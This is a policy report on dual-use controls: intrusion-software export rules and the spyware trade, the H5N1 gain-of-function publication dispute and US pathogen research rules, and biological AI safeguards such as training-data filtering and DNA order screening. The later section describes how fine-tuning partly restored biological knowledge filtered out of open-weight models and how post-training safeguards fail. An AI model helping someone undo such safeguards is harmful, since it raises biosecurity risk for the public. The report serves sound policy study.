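In its answers to common questions, BIS said that information about a flaw and its causes would need no licence, but information for building an exploit that could "reliably and predictably" defeat protections would. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied that manufacturers give priority to flaws that attackers can still exploit reliably despite the protections, so the licence requirement would fall on the most useful reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found the same answers contradictory because they allowed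 a researcher to send a working exploit to the manufacturer but required a licence for information on preparing an exploit for delivery.

The problem also arose within a single laboratory, because many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign and showing them controlled know-how would have been a deemed export. The group could not always avoid this by publishing first, because manufacturers of electrical grid equipment had given it access only under confidentiality agreements. Bratus also listed defensive products that the words "communicate with" seemed to cover, such as the sealed test environments where antivirus companies run captured malware to see what it does.

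These examples are one expert's readings of a draft, not records of refused licences, and Bratus had an obvious interest in the outcome. But BIS had said it knew of no defensive products in scope other than those for penetration testing (breaking into a client's network with permission), and the examples suggest BIS had not understood how defenders work.

### The proposal of 2015

The American draft, published in May 2015, went further than the Wassenaar text required. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS promised to look favourably on sales to most foreign branches of American companies, to commercial partners in certain friendly countries and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would judge other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

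Despite this flexibility, BIS would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no fix exists yet. Attackers use both, so a company must imitate these techniques to test networks realistically. BIS could also demand the source code that performed a product's controlled functions.

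BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, asked for comments, and received almost 300. The Register (2015) reported that critics compared the plan to the encryption limits of the 1990s, and that others worried it would harm bug bounties, payments companies offer to outsiders who report flaws.

Some of the disputed wording came from the Wassenaar list, so BIS could not fix everything by changing its own draft. The United States negotiated the changes shown in the table with the other members in 2016 and 2017. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the result, citing Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting software flaws who had worked to improve the text.

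National versions can still differ. The American definition of responding to an attack covers exchanging "necessary information", while the UK government's 2025 control list also mentions software.

### From the tool to the recipient

The United States finally adopted the controls in BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. They require a licence for the listed tools in principle, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports removes the requirement for most sales. To use it, an exporter has to answer questions about the buyer:

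- Is the buyer in an embargoed country, such as Iran or North Korea? If so, the exception does not apply.
- Does the buyer belong to, or act for, the government of a country that BIS lists as a security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concern? If so, the exporter usually needs a licence, with narrow exemptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- Is it a private buyer in a country on the national-security or arms-embargo list? The exporter needs a licence unless the buyer is an American subsidiary, a bank, an insurer or a medical institution, or needs the tool to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.
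- Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission? If so, the exception does not apply in any country.

An American company can send a tool to a Chinese bank without a licence but needs one to send the same tool to the Chinese police. Whether a Chinese software company can receive it without a licence depends on what the company wants it for. Spyware for police work runs without the permission of the phone's owner, so it doesn't qualify for the exception to the licence requirement, even when the police are in a friendly country.

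In 2015 a product's ability to use zero-day exploits would normally have been enough reason to refuse a licence. Under the new rule, the decision usually depends on the recipient and the purpose. The researcher in the router example no longer needs a licence to send the explanation to Germany. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that private reports to a foreign manufacturer don't need one.

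But the exporter has to find out more about the people involved. In one of the agency's examples, an American company trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a listed country, and the partner invites a few local officials. The company can share controlled tools with the partner's staff but needs a licence if the officials attend.

BIS received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule. According to the Federal Register (2022), one company objected that it would have to check researchers and bug hunters for government ties before communicating with them, which would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement, because a listed government could otherwise obtain the tools through a contractor. BIS also extended the ban on unauthorised use to the encryption exception. Many testing tools contain encryption and fall under the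 older encryption rules, so a seller could otherwise have escaped the ban by adding encryption to a product.

Two features of the rule limit its use for AI. It covers tools "specially designed" or modified for intrusion, which probably excludes a general-purpose model that can also write exploits. BIS also says that running testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and that its regulations do not control services. If the same reasoning applies to API access, a foreign customer could direct an American-hosted model to attack a network without any export. For now, AI companies have to check on their own initiative who their customers are and why they want access, as some do for models capable of hacking.

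### What researchers and companies lost

In the best-known case of the rule disrupting security research, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship in 2015 from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo whose winners hand their exploits to the manufacturers. The organiser said that the company's lawyers had found Japan's version of the Wassenaar rule too vague and cumbersome. The same year, Grant Willcox, a British student, cited the rule when he left some exploits out of his published dissertation, although his university's ethics procedures were also a reason.

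This evidence is anecdotal. Nobody has counted the reports researchers withheld or the conferences they skipped, and people who hold back on a lawyer's advice rarely disclose it. The two cases show that the 2013 text made some people cautious, but not how many.

The official figures are not much more reliable. BIS forecast that the 2021 rule would add 170 licence applications a year. It based 120 of these on past shipments of products already on its list. It had no data on the new entries for hacking tools, so it started from total exports of computer and telecommunications services and assumed that 0.03% of the relevant shipments, or about 50, would need a licence. At 29.6 minutes per form and $30 an hour, it put the total annual cost at $2,520. That covers the time spent filling in forms but not the cost of having lawyers decide whether a form is needed. One commenter called the figure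 a gross underestimate, but no commenter offered a better estimate.

### The human-rights case and the spyware trade

Privacy International cautiously welcomed the 2013 entries in a statement republished by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. It hoped that licensing officers would give weight to human rights before approving sales. The person whose phone a government wants to tap has no say in the sale, but a licence gives at least one outsider a chance to stop it. Spyware also suits this kind of control better than encryption did. Nobody could recall a copy of the encryption program PGP, but spyware customers need a steady supply of new exploits from the seller because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on. A government that licenses the seller can cut off that supply.

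In practice, governments often approved the sales. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence covering many countries and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's emails exposed its dealings with repressive governments. Israel's defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the sale of Predator, a similar product, to Madagascar. In 2017 journalists led by the Dutch outlet De Correspondent reported that, since 2014, the EU governments that answered their questions had approved 317 exports of surveillance technology and refused 14.

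That is a refusal rate of about 4%. The figure covers several kinds of equipment, and it understates the control's effect if some sellers did not apply because they expected a refusal. Officials approved the Italian, Israeli and Greek sales, so a stricter technical definition would not have stopped them.

Companies also moved between countries. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence commander, ran a surveillance business in Cyprus until the police there investigated it in 2019. Then, in Greece, he built up Intellexa, the group that sold Predator. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Such a structure lets a seller choose which country's officials to ask for a licence.

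The control has had some effect. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, a case they could bring only because the product was on the control list. Israel cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37 in late 2021, but it did so years after the control took effect, following scandals over Pegasus and pressure from the United States. In September 2021 the EU extended licensing to unlisted surveillance products if officials warn the exporter that the buyer may use them for repression.

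In November 2021 the United States acted against the sellers themselves by putting NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. As Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains, BIS refuses licences to supply them by default. The listing restricts what the companies can buy from America but does not directly control what they sell. In March 2024 the Treasury went further against Dilian and Intellexa, freezing their American assets and forbidding Americans to do business with them.

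Blacklisting made it harder for NSO to borrow money, but it did not end the spyware trade. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found Predator still in use in 2025. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*, counts at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament among the targets of commercial spyware. One of them, Stelios Kouloglou, had his phone hacked with Pegasus while he was serving on the Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus, which began in 2022, after the United States had blacklisted NSO.

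A blacklist also has to keep up with new names and business models. Techdirt reported that American lawmakers asked the Commerce Department in September 2026 to add Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had described as a hack-for-hire firm, to the list. A company that breaks into accounts for its clients can sell them the stolen information without exporting a tool.

Export law also does little for people spied on in the seller's own country. Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist, was a target of Predator while Intellexa was operating from Athens. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that it took almost five years to get a ruling that acknowledged what had happened. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives linked to Intellexa of hacking into computers, breaching data privacy and violating the confidentiality of communications.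 None of these offences depends on whether the software crossed a border or whether its seller had an export licence.

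## Engineered bird flu and the oversight of dangerous pathogen research

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because ferret airways resemble human ones. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result. By January 2012 H5N1 had killed 340 of the 577 people known to have caught it, but nobody had reported sustained spread from person to person. The two experiments suggested that the virus could gain the ability to spread that way.

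Health officials could use the findings to look for the same changes in wild viruses, but someone who wanted to start a pandemic could also use them as instructions. A licensing officer can at least ask who is buying spyware, but Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish their work in *Science* and *Nature*, where anyone could read it.

### The advisory board's two verdicts

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. In December 2011, the board unanimously advised publishing Fouchier's paper only with certain details of the method removed, as Enemark recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (2017). It gave the same advice on Kawaoka's. Selected researchers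 would still have received the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

The board reasoned that the likely harm of full publication exceeded the benefit. That judgment depended partly on how deadly the virus was, which was unclear. The death rate among confirmed cases was 59%, but the virologist Peter Palese argued that this was too high because doctors counted only patients sick enough to reach a hospital. Others replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30–80%, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. It was also unclear whether a virus that spread between ferrets would spread as easily between people.

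In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In February a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization recommended full publication. The NSABB then looked at revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice in March. The new versions made clear that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board also accepted that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. A third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

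The board had no power to stop either journal from publishing. By 2014 it had given an opinion on only two cases, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye note in *Restricted Science* (2014): the bird flu research and the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which it had quickly cleared for publication in 2005.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no law against publishing dangerous research, so it used export law. An EU regulation required a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, and its list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses. *Science* is an American journal, so in the government's view, emailing the manuscript to its editors would be an export.

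The regulation exempted "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. Fouchier claimed the first exemption, but he had also said the work would help with surveillance, vaccines and drugs. A Dutch official replied that the exemption did not apply. Fouchier at first refused to seek a licence because he did not want to set a precedent (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and eventually applied under protest.

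The Dutch government granted the licence at the end of April 2012. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a letter from European virologists (ESV, 2015). The licence requirement thus delayed Fouchier's paper by a few weeks, while Kawaoka's similar paper came out from a laboratory outside Dutch jurisdiction.

Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists did not need export licences to publish. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017), the judges held that making the virus airborne had a practical purpose, that exceptions to the regulation must be read strictly, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. The judges accepted that licences could delay the spread of scientific information but considered preventing proliferation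 more important.

An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, said that scientists and their lawyers still assumed they had to apply for a licence. A researcher who objected to the requirement would have to sue before applying. It was also unclear whether publishing in a Dutch journal, which foreigners could read online within minutes, would count as an export.

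Enemark thinks the government's real difficulty was that it could only allow or forbid publication. He proposes a licence for "targeted export", which would let scientists send the details to selected recipients. This might have suited the H5N1 papers, since the people monitoring bird flu had the most need to know the mutations. Someone would still have had to choose the recipients and persuade them to keep the details secret, and Enemark admits that targeted export would help scientists' careers less than publication.

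### Listed organisms and types of experiment

A rule can identify dangerous research by the organism being studied or by what the experiment does to it. A list of organisms, like an export list, is easy to follow, but it covers harmless work on listed viruses and misses dangerous work on others. After the Haarlem ruling, Fouchier pointed out that the EU list did not include H7N9, a bird flu virus that had begun infecting people in China that year. He also predicted that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need licences (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*).

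A rule based on the type of experiment targets the danger more closely, but it requires scientists to predict their results. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team had been surprised by its own success. Neither approach accounts for where the work is done, although he also pointed out that the same experiment is far more worrying in wartime Damascus than in a secure laboratory in Rotterdam.

The oldest American rules date from 1996, when Congress ordered the health department to list dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents, and regulate their transfer. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, two more laws restricted who could have access to select agents and tightened oversight. The rules apply to anyone in the United States who holds a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work. They do less to prevent misuse by people who are allowed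 to work with the agents. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who had worked with anthrax legitimately for years.

A 2004 report from the US National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, took the other approach. It is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them: those that would

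- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful;
- make it spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape detection;
- help someone turn it into a weapon.

The NSABB, which the government created in response to the report, proposed a system of oversight in 2007. Successive administrations gave no official response until the bird flu dispute, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The White House issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, during that dispute, as Holtcamp notes in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012).

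The 2012 policy combined the two approaches:

> work to be reviewed = (one of 15 listed agents and toxins) *and* (one of seven types of experiment)

The 15 included highly pathogenic bird flu, the 1918 flu virus, Ebola and the anthrax bacterium. The seven types of experiment resembled Fink's, but added making a population more susceptible to a disease and recreating an extinct pathogen. The first policy told federal agencies to check the projects they funded. A second policy, in September 2014, required scientists and institutions to look for such work themselves (The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*). Requiring both conditions kept the number of reviews small, but an experiment that made an unlisted virus much more contagious needed no review under either policy.

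### From a pause to a review panel

In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Such experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, a broad term for work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

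NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for the riskiest proposals (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The new framework covered any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in humans, if scientists planned to make it more transmissible or more harmful. It had no list of organisms, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. NIH staff decided which proposals to send to a panel at the health department, and by early 2023 they had sent only three.

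Supporters could take that number as evidence that very few scientists do such work. Critics suspected that NIH was referring too little of this work to the panel, but they could not check because the panel met in private. The framework also covered only work that the health department funded. When Boston University scientists made a hybrid coronavirus in 2022, the university said the rules did not cover the study because the government had not funded it (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*).

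In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use policy with the 2017 framework. Category 1 covered certain experiments on a longer list of agents. Category 2 covered work that could create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whether listed or not. Scientists had to identify such work, and a committee at their institution decided which category applied before the funder reviewed it. The policy meant more reviews, but it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

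Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. NIH then cut off "dangerous gain-of-function" projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest (University of Maine's *Research Compliance*). The Chinese news site Huxiu reported that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

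### The ban of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The White House approved the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it eight days later. It keeps the seven types of experiment from 2012 but drops the list of 15 agents. It also replaces review with a ban on federal money:

> prohibited work = (seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes) *and* (could have significant negative consequences for society)

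A biological agent here means almost any microbe or toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant, material or natural resource, so the second condition has to exclude nearly all ordinary microbiology. Significant consequences include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

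A milder category, "potential" gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund it after a new independent board has checked that it does not meet the definition of prohibited work. Whether a project is reviewed or refused therefore depends on whether it "could potentially" produce an outcome or poses a "substantial risk" of one. The policy gives no number for either standard, though a remote technical possibility is not enough for an outcome to count as potential. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medicines and vaccines, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition.

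Scientists must classify their own proposals in writing, and an official at their institution certifies them. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare harmless each year. A scientist or institution that makes a false declaration, or fails to report an unexpected dangerous result, can lose current funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. Funding contracts must also treat compliance as material to payment, so a university that breaks the rules could face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act. Universities therefore have a strong reason to declare borderline work as potentially dangerous, or to avoid it.

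The table compares the American rules.

| Rule | Work covered | Who had to comply | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select-agent rules, from 1996 | Possession and transfer of listed agents | Anyone in the United States who held one | Government regulators |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven types of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Federal funders, then institutions that they funded | Funders, then institutions as well |
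| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federally funded projects | Funders |
| Review framework, 2017 | Making likely pandemic pathogens more dangerous | Projects funded by the health department | A department panel, if NIH referred the project |
| Merged policy, May 2024 | Listed agents, plus any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Federally funded research | Scientists and institutions, then funders |
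| Funding ban, July 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, if the harm could be serious | Federally funded scientists and institutions | Scientists, institutions, funders and one national board |

The 2026 policy indirectly affects some private research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function research every year, but the policy does not forbid it. Companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them could count against the companies in later applications for federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation.

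The rules also exempt purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Otherwise, if a scientist uses software to design a new virus, the rules apply only when someone proposes to make it. An interagency group will monitor research that combines biology and AI.

The ban is not yet fully working. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board. One passage gives them 120 days to publish their guidance, a period that ended on 17 November, but another allows 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until both the guidance and the board exist. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries as late as 16 November 2026, includes no such guidance. The suspension of these projects, which began as a temporary measure, has therefore lasted about a year and a half.

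### What the select-agent rules cost

The best evidence on how much oversight hinders research comes from the older select-agent rules. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws that followed the 2001 attacks. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and divided the number of papers by the US government money awarded for work on each pathogen. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The results are from CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), and the last column is calculated from them.

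| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, which was not listed, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If costs for those two would otherwise have followed the *Klebsiella* trend, they rose to about 3.8 times what they would have been for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and 1.5 times for Ebola (2.3 ÷ 1.5). The Ebola difference is small enough that it might have disappeared with a different comparison microbe.

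Even the anthrax figure is hard to attribute to the rules. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the attacks, and some of the money went to new laboratories and new researchers, who take years to produce papers. Output per dollar would probably have fallen even without the new rules. Dias and colleagues also could not match individual grants to papers. The study does show that the laws did not drive most researchers away, because more scientists and organisations published on both pathogens after 2002. They may well have published still more under lighter rules.

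A count of papers doesn't measure the benefit of the rules, which is any thefts and attacks they prevented. It also doesn't show what the delayed papers might have contained. *Pathogen Security* notes that two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, had raised the possibility that the restrictions could leave society more vulnerable by slowing work on treatments. An extra year without a treatment could matter far more than a higher cost per paper.

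### The dispute over risk and preparedness

People who want tighter rules worry mainly about accidents. A thief has to steal a dangerous virus and release it, but a laboratory worker can catch it without noticing and take it home. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated the risk for a high-containment laboratory that creates a flu virus able to spread between people:

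> expected deaths per year = (chance that a worker is infected) × (chance that the infection starts a pandemic) × (deaths in that pandemic)

They estimated the first term at about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, based on accident reports under the select-agent rules, and used 5–60% for the second. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01–0.1% chance per year that one laboratory starts a pandemic. Using a wide range of assumptions about how many people would die, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

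Fouchier replied that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison, because his had sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is more than a million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, mostly because he multiplied together the protection from each safeguard, as if one failure never made another more likely. Real accidents often involve several failures with the same cause, such as a badly trained worker, so his estimate is much too low. Lipsitch and Inglesby's may be too high for his laboratory, because they applied the record of ordinary laboratories to an unusually careful one.

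The benefit is just as hard to estimate. Virologists say these experiments help them predict how viruses will evolve, choose which outbreaks to worry about and design vaccines in advance. The NSABB partly accepted this when it changed its mind about the bird flu papers. Critics answer that safer methods, such as studying individual viral proteins or weakened strains, can provide much of the same knowledge. They add that a mutation that matters in one strain may not matter in another.

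The 2026 ban has added a dispute about scope. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, said the new one could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials applied it (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

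The paused tuberculosis projects are the critics' best example. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a laboratory accident is very unlikely to start a pandemic. But drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes, and people who develop tuberculosis drugs must study resistance. The old list of 15 agents did not include the tuberculosis bacterium. Under the new policy, whether these projects can proceed depends on how reviewers interpret "significant negative consequences", and nobody can tell the scientists the answer until the review board is working.

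Because NIH funded his work in Rotterdam, Fouchier had to follow American rules as well as Dutch and European ones. The new policy forbids federal funding for any life-science research in countries of concern, partly in response to anger over American support for coronavirus research in Wuhan. But a laboratory that finds other money may continue the same work, and the United States will have lost the right to inspect its plans or attach conditions to them.

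## Biological AI models: filtering training data and screening DNA orders

American rules on pathogen research mostly do not cover computer-based design, but two other controls can apply before anyone makes a virus. AI developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen those orders, because a digital design cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material.

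The first control, filtering training data, has to deal with two kinds of model. A language model learns from text and can explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner. A biological model learns from the sequences of genes or proteins and can propose new ones. This mainly helps people who already have laboratory skills.

### What the developers of Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA, a chain of four chemical units written A, C, G and T. It learns to predict the next letter from the ones before it, much as a chatbot learns English. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, built it with partners including the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, puts the training data at 9 trillion base pairs, or letters. Scientists can use the model to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause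 disease, or to write new DNA. According to The Microbiologist, the model has produced sequences resembling bacterial genomes, and anyone can download its weights, code and training resources.

To reduce misuse, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) from its training data, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. When asked for viruses that infect humans, the model produced only random DNA. Excluding only human viruses would have been a weaker safeguard, since H5N1 mainly infects birds but can also infect people.

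The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that Evo models had designed complete genomes for such viruses, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people and might help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. But the result suggests that a model trained on human viruses could help someone design those too.

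Because of the exclusion, a laboratory developing a vaccine against an animal or human virus gets little help from Evo 2 with that virus. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* presents the open release as a way to help scientists everywhere with human disease, much of which is caused by viruses.

The exclusion is also hard to maintain, because users can train an open-weight model further on the missing genomes, which are in public databases. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters (weights) before and after further training. The tests covered how well the model handled the excluded viruses, predicted the effects of mutations and predicted how harmful a virus would be. The extra training restored some of the missing ability, and the original model already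 held some relevant information despite the exclusion. These results were all computer predictions, so they do not show that anyone could make a working virus with the altered model.

### Filtering the text that a language model reads

Filtering has worked better for language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used the full dataset for one model and a filtered version for the others.

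The filter used a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The stronger version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The milder version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

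The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. One sample question asks which mutations appeared when H5N1 began to spread through the air in a mammal, the sort of detail that the American advisory board first wanted to keep out of Fouchier's paper. The original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format that never showed the model the choices side by side.

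In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, whereas the safeguards developers usually add after the main training tend to fail within several hundred.

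That is a large improvement, but the attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and a government or a well-funded company could use far more. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model can help with an experiment. Filtering also did not stop the models from using information that someone supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find that information with a search tool could also read it without the model. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the combinations they tested held against every attack.

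The claim that filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities also has limited support. The team tested the models on high-school and college biology but excluded virology and medical genomics, the fields where honest users would notice the loss, because those subjects overlapped too much with the material being removed. For a closed model, the team suggests that the developer could train it without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users.

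The two studies' results probably differ partly because the studies filtered out different material. A virus genome is short, complete, and available for anyone to download. Practical knowledge of virology is scattered across many papers, so a model needs more training data to recover it. However, the studies used different models and measures, and neither tested this explanation.

### Restricting the data itself

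Excluding data from training works better if the data are hard to get, so some researchers want to control the data as well. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, would sort biological data into security levels modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest rules would cover the small part that could give a model the most dangerous capabilities, such as new measurements linking changes in a virus to how easily it spreads. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026 by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, also treats the governance of biological data as a separate problem from biological AI tools and DNA orders.

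It makes sense to focus on new data because nobody can withdraw what has already been published. American, European and Japanese databases copy one another's sequences every day, so restricting virus genomes in America alone would achieve very little. Delays in sharing genomes could also slow vaccine development. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and companies abroad began designing vaccines within days. If foreign laboratories had to apply for access, they would need to get it just as quickly during an outbreak.

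### How a DNA company checks an order

Biologists have long ordered DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York showed that this could be dangerous by building infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available pieces of DNA. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. The fragment was harmless by itself, but many suppliers did not check such orders.

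Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace how suppliers responded. A typical check now goes as follows:

1. The customer sends the company the sequence, along with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software moves a window of fixed length along the sequence and compares each stretch with a database of known organisms.
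3. If the closest match is a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order.
4. A specialist looks at what the matching stretch does. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so a match may mean nothing.
5. The company checks whether the customer is real and has a good reason to want the material. It then fills the order or refuses it, and it may report the customer to the authorities.

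Steps 2 to 4 are sequence screening, which can identify smallpox DNA but not whether the buyer is a terrorist. Step 5 is customer screening, which checks the buyer but not the DNA.

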